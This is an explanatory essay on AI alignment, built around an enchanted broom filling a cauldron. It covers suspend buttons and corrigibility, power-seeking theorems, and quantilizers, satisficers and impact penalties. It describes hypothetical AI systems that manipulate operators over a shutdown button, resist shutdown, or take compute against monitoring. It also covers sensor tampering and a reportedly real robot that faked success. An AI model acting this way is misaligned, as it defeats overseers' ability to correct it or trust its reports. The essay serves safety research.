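Yudkowsky and Soares both considered adding a suspend button to the score. The simplest version awards a point for a full cauldron if nobody has pressed the button, and a point for being suspended if somebody has. Suspending itself is probably easier than keeping a cauldron full, so the broom can raise its expected score by tricking Mickey into pressing the button. If suspension looked harder, the broom would do better to keep him away from the button. The broom could also earn the point for being suspended while a helper it had built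 kept pouring.

Another version adds a correction, θ, to make the two cases equally attractive:

U = U_normal if the button is off
U = U_suspend + θ if the button is on
θ = max E[U_normal] − max E[U_suspend]

U_normal is the score for a full cauldron, and U_suspend is the score for being suspended. The correction, θ, is the best expected score from normal work minus the best expected score from suspension. It removes the broom's reason to press the button or guard it, but also its reason to keep the button working. If the broom does something that makes suspension less likely to succeed, the expected U_suspend falls and θ rises to compensate, so the broom loses nothing. The broom therefore behaves as though nobody would ever press the button. It would not deliberately sabotage the button, but it would let someone delete the button's code as unused, and it might build helpers that ignore the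 button.

When Soares gave the Google talk, he knew of no method that met all three of MIRI's conditions: operators should be able to switch the system's goal, and the system should have no incentive to control the switch but should have an incentive to keep its ordinary work from breaking the switch by accident.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) offers a more recent answer, a procedure that its abstract claims can make nearly any goal accept changes through approved channels without sacrificing performance. The procedure includes having the system predict the reward it would receive if it could prevent such changes without penalty. Developers might apply it to a narrow target before writing that target into a network, but they would then have to write in something more complicated than "the cauldron is full".

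### Parts of the system that never finish

Parts of a system can have goals of their own, apart from the top-level goal. In the Google talk, MIRI's Soares gave the example of a subprocess that tries to use the system's memory as well as possible. Even when the cauldron is full, memory use can always improve a little, and more memory would always help. If developers can't tell whether some part of the system is ingeniously pursuing a goal like this, a safe top-level goal may not protect them. Soares therefore reserved the term "Task AGI" for a system in which both the system as a whole and every optimizing subroutine have bounded tasks.

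Unlike an ordinary subproblem, this kind of subprocess has a goal, such as "use as little memory as possible", that never ends and doesn't depend on the plan for filling the cauldron. "Fetch a bucket" is an ordinary subproblem because it comes from that plan and ends when the broom has a bucket.

Ordinary computers have had memory managers for decades without this trouble, because a memory manager can do little except move data around. The danger depends on how much planning ability the subprocess can use. In the design that Wentworth and Shah discussed, one general search serves many different callers. If the memory subprocess could call it too, it could look for ways to get more memory as ingeniously as the broom looks for ways to fill the cauldron.

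Retargeting the outermost call would not change such a subprocess. Developers would need to find every part of the network that can start a search and check the target of each search. Researchers do not know whether trained networks contain subprocesses like this, although the maze network's pull towards the corner persisted after the edits to its destination.

### The same task as part of a larger plan

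People fill containers all the time without flooding the building, partly because filling a container is rarely anyone's final goal. Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell developed this idea in 2025, using the example of someone whose only goal in life is to bake a chocolate cake. Once the cake is done, this person doesn't care if the oven melts. But the baker has no cocoa powder and must first buy some. If the oven melts during the shopping trip, there will be no cake. The baker must therefore get the cocoa without ruining anything else the cake requires, a limit that doesn't apply to the final goal of baking the cake.

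The limits get broader in a restaurant, where the cake is one order among many. The chef doesn't know what tomorrow's customers will order, so it makes sense to avoid wasting ingredients or damaging tools in general. Other chefs work in the same kitchen, so it also makes sense to put the eggs where they will look for them. Clean plates and counter space are useful for almost every dish, so a chef working for the restaurant's success would leave them for whoever needed them, while one whose final goal was a single cake might take them all. Wentworth and Lorell think these limits look a lot like corrigibility.

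The same reasoning applies if the broom is filling the cauldron because a sorcerer needs the water for a spell at two o'clock, and the sorcerer also needs dry books and a swept floor. The fourth extra bucket still adds 0.0000625 to the chance of a full cauldron, but it uses time the broom could spend sweeping, and it might splash the books. The larger plan discourages extra effort that would interfere with anything else the plan depends on, without anyone having to list those things. A commenter on the essay similarly explained that subgoals seem safer because a higher goal usually produces several at once, and none matters enough to override the rest.

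Now suppose developers retarget the outermost call to "fill the cauldron". There is no longer a broader goal that gives the system a reason to keep the books dry. Its subgoals still have limits, but only those that help fill the cauldron. For example, the broom will be careful with its bucket for as long as it needs one. If Wentworth and Lorell are right about where the limits come from, a simple version of retargeting removes the larger plan that made filling the cauldron fairly safe. This conclusion combines their argument with Wentworth's account of the outermost call.

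Careful habits might survive the edit, as the Sokoban network's preference for short paths would, but they are weak protection against a search that can find a higher-scoring plan without them. This applies even to a network that has learned to work tidily whatever its goal, perhaps by practising thousands of jobs as parts of larger plans.

A better reply is that developers should copy the limits along with the task. In the discussion of the essay, Wentworth described each instrumental goal as an optimization problem with its own constraints. The new target would then be "fill the cauldron without making other jobs in the workshop harder", written in whatever form the network already uses for its own subproblems. He and Lorell suggest going further and building systems in which even the top-level goal has the form of a subgoal, rather than a final goal of the usual kind. They hope that very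 different final goals lead to much the same constraints, so that a system could respect those constraints without knowing the larger plan.

Whether developers could do this depends on how a network keeps its subgoals from interfering with the rest of a plan. Another commenter suggested two possibilities. The network might check each proposed step against its final goal and reject steps that would do damage. Developers would then have no separate constraints to copy, and changing the final goal would change what the checks protect. Or the network might apply general limits to every subproblem, such as a preference for local, reversible changes, so that it doesn't have to check every combination of steps. These limits could survive retargeting, or developers could copy them into the new target. Wentworth and Lorell list the form of the constraints as a question for future research.

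There is also disagreement about whom the constraints would protect. The chefs all work for the same restaurant. One critic predicted that a system built to serve instrumental goals in general would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, since these are useful for nearly everything. Wentworth answered that it would build them only where this didn't interfere with other plans, and would leave them available for those plans. Another commenter remembered a friend playing loud music in a forest at night. The group thought it was harmless because no other people were nearby, but the commenter worried about the sleeping animals. Similarly, a retargeted broom could avoid disrupting any job it recognises in the workshop and still flood the neighbours.

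## One outcome or three: what the power-seeking theorems say about narrow targets

The enchanted broom kept pouring because its score rewarded every small rise in the probability of a full cauldron. Another argument for expecting capable systems to gather power doesn't depend on the details of any one score. If you count the possible goals, the argument goes, most are easier to achieve by staying switched on and keeping options open. If that were also true of narrow targets, choosing a small task would protect developers much less than it seems to.

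The evidence here consists of theorems. Nobody disputes the proofs. The disagreement is over what they imply about a system whose goal somebody chose.

### Counting rankings

Suppose a system has to go through one of two doors and can't come back. The left door leads to a single outcome, A. The right door leads to a room where the system can choose among three outcomes, B, C and D. Nobody knows which outcome the system prefers, so we treat every ranking of the four as equally likely.

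There are 24 possible rankings of the four outcomes, and each outcome comes first in six of them. The best outcome is therefore on the left in six rankings and on the right in 18, so the system goes right in three-quarters of them. This happens even if the system doesn't value having a choice, because its favourite outcome is more likely to be one of the three on the right.

Swapping outcomes gives the same answer. If a ranking has A at the top, exchanging A with B, C or D makes the system go right instead. Every ranking that favours the left door therefore has three partners that favour the right one, and no two left-favouring rankings share a partner.

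In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) applied this kind of reasoning to Markov decision processes, which are models with a list of states, actions that move a system between them, and a reward for being in each state. Suppose one action opens up a copy of everything that another action offers, and perhaps more, and the system can't reach those states any other way. Then the first action is optimal at least as often as the second across all the ways of assigning the same rewards to different states.

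Such models usually represent shutdown as a state with no exit, like the left door. If a system maximizes its average reward over unlimited time, most reward functions therefore favour avoiding shutdown. The researchers' example is the video game Pac-Man with its usual scoring removed. When the player is about to meet a ghost, most reward functions favour turning away, because dying leads to one "game over" screen while turning away keeps thousands of possible futures open.

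### From optimal systems to retargetable ones

Real systems are rarely optimal, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the tendency to seek power doesn't depend on optimality. It requires only that a decision-maker's choices change in the right way when its goal changes.

Write θ for the setting that determines what the decision-maker aims for, such as a list of scores for the possible outcomes. Write f(X | θ) for the probability that it ends up with an outcome in the set X. Let L be the set of outcomes on the left and R the set on the right. A permutation, φ, gives the same scores to different outcomes. The decision-maker is retargetable from L to R if there is a permutation φ such that, for every θ,

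if f(L | θ) > f(R | θ), then f(R | φ·θ) > f(L | φ·θ)

One fixed swap turns every goal that sends the system left into one that sends it right. This idea is broader than Wentworth's retargeting because θ could also be the reward developers use to train a system from scratch.

The main theorem uses several swaps at once. Call all the permutations of θ its orbit. A decision-maker is n-retargetable if, for each θ, someone can find n permutations that meet three conditions:

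1. Each permutation turns every left-favouring setting in the orbit into a right-favouring one.
2. The resulting settings are all ones that the decision-maker can take.
3. Two different permutations never produce the same setting, even from different starting points.

It follows that every orbit contains at least n times as many settings that favour R as settings that favour L:

number with f(R | θ′) > f(L | θ′) ≥ n × number with f(L | θ′) > f(R | θ′)

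In the door example, n is 3 because A can swap with B, C or D. The orbit has 24 settings, and 18 is exactly three times six.

The result covers players who seek the lowest score as well as those who seek the highest. Turner and Tadepalli give Pac-Man three possible endings, death, a cherry and an apple, and assign them scores of 10, 5 and 0 in every possible order. A player who seeks the highest score avoids death in four of the six orders. So does a player who seeks the lowest score, because one of the two fruits has the lowest score in four of the orders. The theorem doesn't apply to a player who chooses death whatever the scores, because that player isn't retargetable.

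A system also needs some ability before it can be retargetable. In the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an early learning algorithm called DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room, so no choice of reward can send it elsewhere. An algorithm that explored better would leave to get a sword outside the room if the sword gave more reward than the key inside. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that learning algorithms become more retargetable as they improve.

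A network that suits Wentworth's method is therefore likely to meet the theorem's conditions. The implications for a particular target depend on the meaning of "most" in the theorem.

### What "most" counts

The theorem counts permutations of a goal and gives each equal weight, regardless of how likely developers are to choose it or training is to produce it. Turner and colleagues acknowledged this in a footnote to the earlier paper and added in their discussion that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

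Turner and Tadepalli give an example of a goal that goes against the majority. If the player in *Montezuma's Revenge* earns a point for being at the start and nothing for being anywhere else, any reasonable training method will produce a player that stays put. If the point is instead at the end of the game, a good enough player will survive every trap in the temple to reach it. Both goals are in the same orbit, but a player with the first goal has no reason to move just because the second exists.

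Most permutations of a realistic task are also unlike anything an engineer would ask for. Suppose the target is a working pump design by Friday. Permuting it means shuffling the scores among all the ways the world could be on Friday. A typical result gives full marks to some worlds with a pump design and some without one, in no pattern that anyone could describe.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes this objection in general terms. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he concentrates on the optimal-policy theorem and points out that an agent maximizes its own values, not permutations of them. He thinks the most natural defence is that an agent that accepts shutdown might seem lucky to do so, since slightly different training could have given it one of the many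 permuted goals that favour resisting. He finds it hard to assess whether that is true.

Near misses matter for retargeting because an edit might fail. When edits to the maze-solving network failed, it often still headed for its old corner. An error like that depends on the network's history, so studying the old goal would predict it better than counting outcomes. The count would be a good guide if failed edits landed on a random permutation of the intended target, but the little evidence available suggests they don't.

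The count also depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large collection of harmless states, such as counting sheep. An agent can move between these states but can never leave Dreamland. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it over the other rooms.

Defenders of the theorem can either accept this conclusion, which would mean that developers could make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland, or reply that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between counting sheep and being switched off. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but it would mean that the number of states was never a good guide to the agent's behaviour.

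The argument is especially convincing for a bounded task. A system that evaluates states only by whether the pump design is finished gives every state in Dreamland the same score, so adding more of them changes nothing.

### When both doors complete the task

The first example assumed that the system ranks all four outcomes without ties. A bounded task usually produces many ties, because each outcome either completes the task or doesn't. The table counts the possible tasks of this kind by how many of the four outcomes complete them, and compares the best outcome behind each door.

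| Outcomes that complete the task | Tasks that favour the right door | Tasks that favour the left door | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Two | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Three | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| All four | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The theorem holds in every row, but only because it ignores ties. A task that can be completed behind either door gives the system no reason to prefer the right one. Ties also occur in one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples. A Pac-Man player who picks at random among endings worth at least 3 points favours survival in two of the six orders and is equally likely to choose death or fruit in the other four.

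When outcomes tie, the system's choice depends on how it breaks ties. If all four outcomes complete the task and the system picks one at random, it will go right three times in four, because three of the four outcomes are there. If the target subtracts even a tiny amount for going right, the system will go left every time. So when a task is easy to complete, a small penalty for effort can outweigh any number of extra options.

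When success is uncertain, however, the system's choice depends on each door's chance of success, not on the number of outcomes. Suppose the left door gives a 0.99 chance of completing the task and the right door gives 0.999. A system that maximizes its expected score goes right, because even a small increase in the chance of success raises that score. If the two probabilities were swapped, it would go left.

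The target scores only two results, "done" and "not done", so it has one other permutation, which gives the point for failure. That goal favours the left door, where the chance of failure is 0.01 instead of 0.001. The system with the actual target clearly prefers the other door, but counting permutations would not have predicted this choice, because one permutation favours each door.

This distinction affects how to read AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's famous example of a machine that turns the whole Earth into computing equipment to prove a mathematical conjecture. In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner argued that such a narrow objective "is not special", and predicted that most possible formal objectives would lead a highly intelligent system to take over the world. But he explained the behaviour of Minsky's machine by arguing that leaving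 resources to people would lower its chance of finding a proof. That argument is about one chosen target, and whether it is correct doesn't depend on what most other goals would lead a system to do.

### Options, power and resources

Having more options is also different from having more resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists resources, survival, unchanged goals, better thinking and better technology as convergent instrumental goals. Gallow tested this list in *Instrumental Divergence* using decision theory. He imagined a superintelligent agent, Sia, with desires drawn at random from all possible desires, and asked which choices she would be more likely to make.

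Gallow proved that, for any two one-off choices, random desires are as likely to favour one as the other. This is consistent with the example of the doors, where the right-hand door has the advantage only because the system picks the final outcome, and so compares A with the best of B, C and D. If chance picked the outcome instead, the system would compare A with the average of the three, and the advantage would disappear.

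Gallow found three biases. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, and in many decisions she is more likely to keep her desires than to change them. She is also more likely to make choices that allow further choices later, which agrees with the theorems. He found no general bias towards acquiring resources, improving her own thinking or staying alive.

His Russian roulette example shows that an option can lead to more later choices while making survival less likely. Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of death. Each time she survives, she faces the same choice again. Because playing leads to more possible choices, Sia is more likely to play than to take the safe option if her desires are random.

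Turner and colleagues conjectured, but didn't claim to have proved, that optimal systems would accumulate resources at the expense of others. They said they didn't yet understand formally when or why power-seeking systems take power from other agents. Thorstad regards this as a large gap. The theorem concerns avoiding shutdown, while the argument for catastrophe requires systems that seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. The theorem also treats "power" as the ability to achieve a range of goals, so a system can gain it in order to help people or save whales.

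Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between the two sides. He concludes that the idea that power is useful for most goals is at least partly true, but that it may be of limited use for prediction because there isn't always a way to rank an agent's options by how much power they give.

With a known, bounded task, that ranking may not be needed. We can compare a second broom with a locked workshop door by how much each raises the chance of a full cauldron and what penalty each incurs under the target, without deciding which gives the first broom more power.

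In Gallow's bounded example, Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or inventing new technology would be irrational because it would delay the milk. This shows that a narrow target can make gathering resources a waste of time, but it relies on the task being quick. Thorstad quotes an example from Russell in which a system has to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks, it gives everyone tumours so that it can test millions of compounds on them at once, which is the fastest way to find a cure. Both targets reward speed, but curing cancer takes so much work that a huge detour saves time overall.

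Gallow also proved that for any available act in a realistic decision, some possible desires make that act better than every alternative. So for some targets, the best plan is to finish the job and stop. The proof doesn't help with writing such a target, because it works by giving a high score to the act itself.

### Useful things that agents don't pursue

An agent may not pursue resources even when they would help it. Gallow observes that a billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. Thorstad similarly notes that he could use the money from robbing a bank, but he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne extend the point to countries, which often seek power without destroying all their rivals, perhaps because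 they give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

These examples weaken the case that AI systems in general will seek power no matter what they must give up for it, but they are less reassuring about a system with a narrow target. Thorstad refrains from robbing the bank because he cares about several things at once. A system retargeted to "finish the pump design", like the retargeted broom, would have lost any such concerns its old goal included. It might still avoid robbing a bank because it could get caught, but it would have no objection to the robbery itself.

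Thorstad's possible answer is that modern systems understand far more than the literal wording of a goal. He asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he suggested infecting everyone with tumours, the model refused and replied that the aim was to save lives and reduce suffering. He takes this as evidence that language models are much less likely to exploit a badly specified goal.

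That is evidence about a model that received an instruction. Training had already given the model some tendency to interpret instructions sensibly, and the instruction left that tendency in place. Editing the top-level target might remove it. Turner's dissertation points out that a system may know what people wanted and still not do it if its search has a different target. To keep the protection Thorstad describes, developers would have to include the sensible interpretation in the new target.

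Turner and colleagues respond to the objection that real goals aren't random by warning that even well-meaning designers may find it hard to choose goals that don't reward harmful power-seeking. This warning doesn't follow from counting the goals that favor power-seeking, so it needs an argument about particular targets.

### When a narrow target makes resources worth having

For a single target, the comparison is fairly simple. Let p₀ be the chance of completing the task with the resources already available, and p₁ the chance after acquiring more. Let r be the risk that trying to acquire them ruins the task, and c whatever the target subtracts for making the attempt. If success is worth one point, the attempt is worthwhile when

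(1 − r) × p₁ − c > p₀

When a task is easy, the system has little to gain from acquiring more resources. Suppose it has a 0.99 chance of finishing the pump design, and extra computing power would raise that to 0.999. Trying to get the computing power is a bad idea if the risk of ruin is above about 0.9%, even if the target doesn't penalize the attempt. If the attempt is perfectly safe, a penalty of 0.01 points is enough to prevent it.

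Suppose instead that the task is a hard research problem, with a 10% chance of being solved with the available computing power and a 20% chance with ten times as much. The system should accept any risk of ruin below 50% to get the extra computing power. A penalty of 0.01 points for trying makes almost no difference. The penalty would have to exceed 0.1 points to prevent a perfectly safe attempt.

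Resources aren't worth acquiring if they arrive after the deadline, if the system lacks something they can't supply, such as the result of a year-long experiment, or if the task is certain to succeed without them. But if a failed attempt to get them does no harm and the target doesn't penalize it, any improvement in the chance of success is a reason to try. Asking for more computing time may be such a case, since the worst likely outcome is a refusal.

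Taking computing time without permission is riskier, because people may notice and end the run. Monitoring that catches one theft in a hundred is enough to make stealing a bad plan in the pump example, but it would have to catch more than half in the research example.

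## The cauldron again, with a milder optimizer

The enchanted broom kept pouring because its search always took the plan with the highest expected score, however small the gain. Researchers have proposed several ways to limit such a system. A satisficer accepts any plan that is good enough. A quantilizer picks at random from the better part of a set of trusted plans. An impact penalty subtracts points for side effects.

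Satisficers and quantilizers are forms of mild optimization because they change how the search chooses. An impact penalty changes the objective, but the search still optimizes it as hard as it can.

Taylor et al. (2016), a survey of open problems in alignment, describes the aim of mild optimization as a system that tries only as hard as it needs to. It adds that many existing systems are mild only because they lack the resources and ability to optimize harder, so developers can rely on this mildness less as the systems improve. There is a theorem about how much harm the quantilizer can do, but the arguments about the other two are thought experiments. Nobody has built any of the three into a retargeted network.

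### Accepting any plan that is good enough

Suppose the broom accepts a plan whenever

P(full | plan) ≥ 0.95

In the earlier example, the cauldron looked full and the broom was 99.9% sure that it was. The remaining 0.1% doubt gave a maximizing broom a reason to keep pouring, but a satisficing broom can stop because 99.9% is above its threshold. Mickey doesn't need to give it a second camera or penalize it for using buckets.

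However, the rule doesn't rank the plans that pass. Carrying water by the bucket might have a 97% chance of filling the cauldron, and diverting a river through the workshop a 99.99% chance. Both pass, so the broom's choice depends on which plan its search reaches first. A person would probably think of the bucket before the river, but a learned search that acquired its skill on very hard problems might reach the river first. Taylor et al. describe a system that must make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% probability. The first plan it considers might be to make as many as physically possible, which passes easily.

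A satisficer's threshold sets a minimum for success but doesn't limit effort, so the satisficer can also accept a plan to build a maximizer, which would almost certainly fill the cauldron. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* points out that the system might even rewrite itself as a maximizer.

### Choosing at random from trusted plans

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer to deal with these problems. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the method, which starts from a distribution of plans people have some reason to trust, such as the plans a person might carry out, weighted by how likely the person is to choose each one. The system ranks the plans by expected score, keeps the top fraction q, and draws one at random according to the original weights.

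If q is 100%, the system imitates the person. As q shrinks, it behaves more like a maximizer limited to the person's plans.

Write p(a) for the probability of plan a in the trusted distribution. After the system discards everything outside the top fraction, the remaining probabilities grow by a factor of 1/q, so

probability of choosing a ≤ p(a) / q

Since no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely, the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. This limit is ten times for the top 10% and 100 times for the top 1%. It holds even if developers don't know which plans are harmful and every harmful plan has a high score. No other rule with the same limit achieves a higher expected score.

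Suppose the trusted distribution contains a million equally likely plans, one of which is harmful. With q at 1%, the system keeps 10,000 plans. If the harmful plan is among them, the system has a one in 10,000 chance of choosing it, and no chance otherwise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple. A maximizer is more like someone who searches the whole heap for the apple with the highest score, which might be the rotten one.

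This works well here because most things a person would do with a bucket would fill the cauldron. The trusted distribution also makes a quantilizer unlikely to build a maximizer, provided that people hardly ever build one when they need water.

The random draw alone doesn't give this protection. Turner and Tadepalli include quantilizers among the decision-makers their power-seeking theorem can cover. A quantilizer that draws from every possible plan, with no preference for ordinary ones, could still tend to seek power.

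### When only one plan in a billion works

The limit becomes much weaker when successful plans are rare. Suppose one trusted plan in a billion solves the task. If q stays at 1%, the system keeps ten million plans for each one that works, so its chance of success is one in ten million. To make success likely, developers have to set q at about one in a billion. If harmful plans are one in a million, the limit on the risk is then

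0.000001 / 0.000000001 = 1,000

A probability can't be greater than 1, so this limit rules out nothing. The table gives the limit for easier tasks. For each task, one plan in a million is harmful, and q is just small enough that the system keeps only plans that work.

| Trusted plans that solve the task | q | Limit on the risk of a harmful plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
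| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in a million | 0.0001% | none |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0000001% | none |

The limit disappears once harmful plans are as common as successful ones, but the system won't necessarily do harm. If harmful plans were no better than others at solving the task, the chance of choosing one would still be one in a million. But harmful plans are most likely to have an advantage on hard tasks. In the research example from the discussion of power-seeking, ten times as much computing power doubled the chance of success, so plans that seize computing power would be more common among the successful plans than in the trusted distribution as a whole.

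A quantilizer therefore suits ordinary engineering much better than open research problems. If experienced engineers design a pump, perhaps one proposal in ten will work, and q can be 10%. If thousands of researchers have failed to solve a problem, their proposals may not include a solution for the quantilizer to choose. Taylor et al. consider the main difficulty to be finding a distribution that is safe to draw from, yet good enough that a random plan from its top 1% probably solves the task.

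*When to use quantilization* reaches a similar conclusion. The method needs a task where outperforming people by a modest factor is enough, and where people have expressed everything important either in the system's target or in how they act. The essay calls for experiments and leaves open whether any really important task meets these conditions.

Developers could look for a better distribution by having a capable network propose the plans. If one in 100 of its proposals solved the research problem, q could go back up to 1%. But the assumed rate of one harmful plan in a million was for plans proposed by people. Developers would need separate evidence of how often the network proposes harmful plans, and getting it might be about as hard as checking the plans.

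They could also split the problem into easier steps. Suppose a project has nine steps and the system takes the top 10% at each. Together these choices are as selective as a single choice with q at one in a billion, because 0.1⁹ = 0.000000001. If each step has its own one-in-a-million chance of harm, the total risk is at most 9 × 10 × 0.000001, or nine in 100,000, which is a useful limit.

That limit doesn't cover harm from a combination of steps. A particular combination of nine choices can become a billion times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. For example, each line of a computer program might look ordinary while the whole program does something no trusted programmer would have written. MIRI likewise reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

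Another variant drops the best-scoring plans as well as the poor ones, on the grounds that a plan with an unusually high score has probably exploited a mistake in the target. A commenter in *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end* accepts this for a job like stacking blocks, if the disasters are in the top 0.01% and a plan at the 99th percentile is good enough. But if only one plan in a billion solves a problem, the variant would discard that plan.

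### Subtracting points for side effects

Impact penalties don't need a trusted distribution of plans. Taylor et al. describe a version by Armstrong and Levinstein that has the same do-nothing baseline as Yudkowsky's penalty but covers only a few key features of the world. For the cauldron, the score could be

score = P(full | plan) − λ × D(V with the plan, V if the broom does nothing)

V is the list of features, such as how much water is on the floor. For each case, the broom predicts how likely each value of V is, and D measures the distance between the two predictions. The number λ sets the size of the penalty.

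One choice for D is the earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one prediction into the other. Suppose V is only the number of litres on the floor, and the floor stays dry if the broom does nothing. A plan with a 1% chance of spilling ten litres then has a distance of 0.1, while one that is sure to spill 500 litres has a distance of 500. If λ is 0.001, the penalties are 0.0001 and 0.5 points, so the broom won't flood the workshop just to be slightly surer of a full cauldron.

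This version keeps the loophole from Yudkowsky's cancer example, because it also counts the benefits people wanted as impact. Taylor et al. imagine a system that has to build someone a house with little impact. Living in the house would affect the owner's life and career, so the system can reduce its penalty by building the house and then keeping the owner out. Similarly, if the broom's list included what happens in the workshop after 1 pm, the broom could fill the cauldron and then stop the sorcerer from using the water.

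Taylor et al. suggest exempting effects that follow from achieving the goal, such as the owner moving in. That would remove this incentive, but it would also exempt harmful effects of achieving the goal, such as the house later collapsing because of a bad design.

An impact penalty also gives a full-strength search something else to optimize, which is why Arbital distinguishes low impact from mild optimization. A system told to paint one car pink with little impact may work as hard as it can to push its impact towards zero, and this could produce strange behaviour. Arbital's preferred system would paint the car, keep its side effects fairly small, and stop.

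### Changing the selection rule takes a second edit

Wentworth's procedure in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* changes the target of a network's search but not how the search chooses between plans. A search that took the best-scoring plan before the edit will still do so afterwards, for the new target. Developers could include an impact penalty in the edit, because the penalty is part of the score. To get a satisficer or a quantilizer, they would normally have to find and change the selection rule as well.

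Making a search milder may be harder than changing its target. In the Sokoban network, path segments compete until one route wins, and that competition has no single threshold that researchers could lower from "best" to "good enough". Other networks may have a simpler arrangement, but none of the experiments on mazes, Sokoban or language models tried to make a search milder.

Developers would also have to decide which runs of the search should become milder. If they changed the routine that the outermost call shares with the inner runs, every run would accept a 95% chance of success. A project with 20 essential steps might then succeed only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). If they changed only the outermost call, the broom would accept a plan that is probably good enough, but the inner runs would still pursue steps like "fetch a bucket" at full strength.

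A quantilizer needs a trusted distribution too, and not every search has one. Shah had imagined a network that produces a shortlist of plans and picks the best, which already works rather like a quantilizer. If the network draws ten plans independently and each has a one in a million chance of being harmful, the chance that the shortlist contains any harmful plan is at most ten in a million, whatever target the network uses for the final choice. This assumes that changing the target doesn't also change how the network produces the shortlist.

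So Shah's reason for doubting retargeting is also a reason to expect less danger from it. Wentworth's search has no such shortlist, so a new target can change nearly everything it considers. That makes retargeting more effective, but it leaves no fixed set of ordinary plans for a quantilizer to draw from.

Training is another way to change the selection rule. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, written in a research programme with Wentworth as mentor, argues that developers can easily design training objectives that push a learned planner towards milder optimization. It recommends setting the strength of the search according to how reliably the system represents its goal. This suits retargeting, because developers would have good reason to doubt the accuracy of a target they had written by hand. But retargeting's advantage was that it needed no further training, and more training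 might also alter the target.

If developers can do neither, they have to leave the search at full strength and limit it from outside, for example by fixing its running time.

### Writing mildness into the target

A tempting shortcut is to change the target from "the cauldron is full" to "be 95% sure the cauldron is full". This resembles the satisficer's rule, but it behaves very differently. A satisficer uses the 95% before it acts, to judge whether a plan is good enough. As a target, the same words describe something for the search to bring about, namely a high level of confidence in the system itself. A full-strength search would then maximize

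P(the broom is at least 95% sure at 1 pm)

This probability never quite reaches 1 either, so the broom still has a reason to keep working. But it can now raise the probability by manipulating its camera and memory, because its confidence depends on them as well as on the water. Suppose honest pouring gives it a 98% chance of being sure enough at 1 pm, because the camera might fog up. If it could play itself a recording of a full cauldron and delete its memory of doing so, the chance might be 99.9%. The search would choose the recording, even with the cauldron empty.

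A simpler form of the same problem seems more likely in practice. Suppose the broom is already 96% sure that the cauldron is full, and looking underneath might reveal a crack. The broom has already met its 95% target, so looking can't help and could push its confidence below the target. It therefore has an incentive to check too little, whereas the original broom checked too much.

Taylor et al. discuss a related case, in which a system has to put a sandwich in a room and people judge its success by a camera, a scale and a human observer. The system could put a printed picture in front of the camera and a rock on the scale, or even replace its own sensor readings with a simulation. Taylor et al. doubt that a system would do this for a sandwich, since making one is easier, but think it more likely when the real task is very difficult. This is a problem for research targets, because becoming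 sure of a solution could be far easier than finding one.

A simple version has reportedly happened with a robot. In the discussion below Arbital's list, a commenter recounted a conversation with the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn about a robot that was supposed to put a block into a slot. Her team had trained it to recognize success and then to produce whatever it recognized as success. The robot held the block far from the slot, in a position where the block appeared to its cameras to be inside. The commenter thought that giving the robot its joint positions had fixed the problem.

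The mistake can also happen entirely within a plan. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner that can adjust the future states it imagines. With this kind of planning, a small change to an imagined state can make a learned world model register the goal as reached when it hasn't been. This only requires a search that is good at finding whatever satisfies the check, even if it has no wish to deceive itself.

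A more careful target would refer to the broom's present estimate of what a plan will do to the water:

score = the smaller of P(full | plan) and 0.95

A recording of a full cauldron doesn't raise this score, because the broom can predict while planning that the cauldron will stay empty. All plans with at least a 95% chance of success get the same score, so the broom has no reason to put in further effort. In effect, this puts the satisficer's rule into the target. It would work only if the network's search can accept targets that score its own estimates, not just targets that describe the world, and nobody knows whether a trained network would allow that. The broom could also still divert the river. Adding a small penalty per bucket would bring back the earlier problem with useful actions that Mickey forgot to penalize.

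Taylor et al. suggest a more ambitious possibility, which is to build an imaginary opponent into the goal. The opponent may attach hidden harm to any plan, as long as the average harm in the trusted distribution stays at some small value k. Its best move is to put all the harm on the plan whose probability the system has increased most. If S(a) is the probability that the system chooses plan a, and the maximum is over all plans, the target becomes

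score = expected task score − k × max [S(a) / p(a)]

To score well, the system has to avoid making any plan much more likely than it was before. For a given limit on that increase, quantilizing gives the best expected task score. A full-strength search with this target would therefore lead the system to act as a quantilizer, with no separate change to the search's selection rule.

Giving a bonus to ordinary plans would not have the same effect. *When to use quantilization* explains that a system with such a bonus still tends to settle on one plan, which could contain any amount of hidden harm. The opponent's version avoids this by scoring the whole random choice. Developers would have to write both the trusted distribution and the idea of a random choice into the network, which is much more than a single concept. The target would also not help with a problem that only one in a billion plans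 from the trusted distribution solves.

### Tests on recent models

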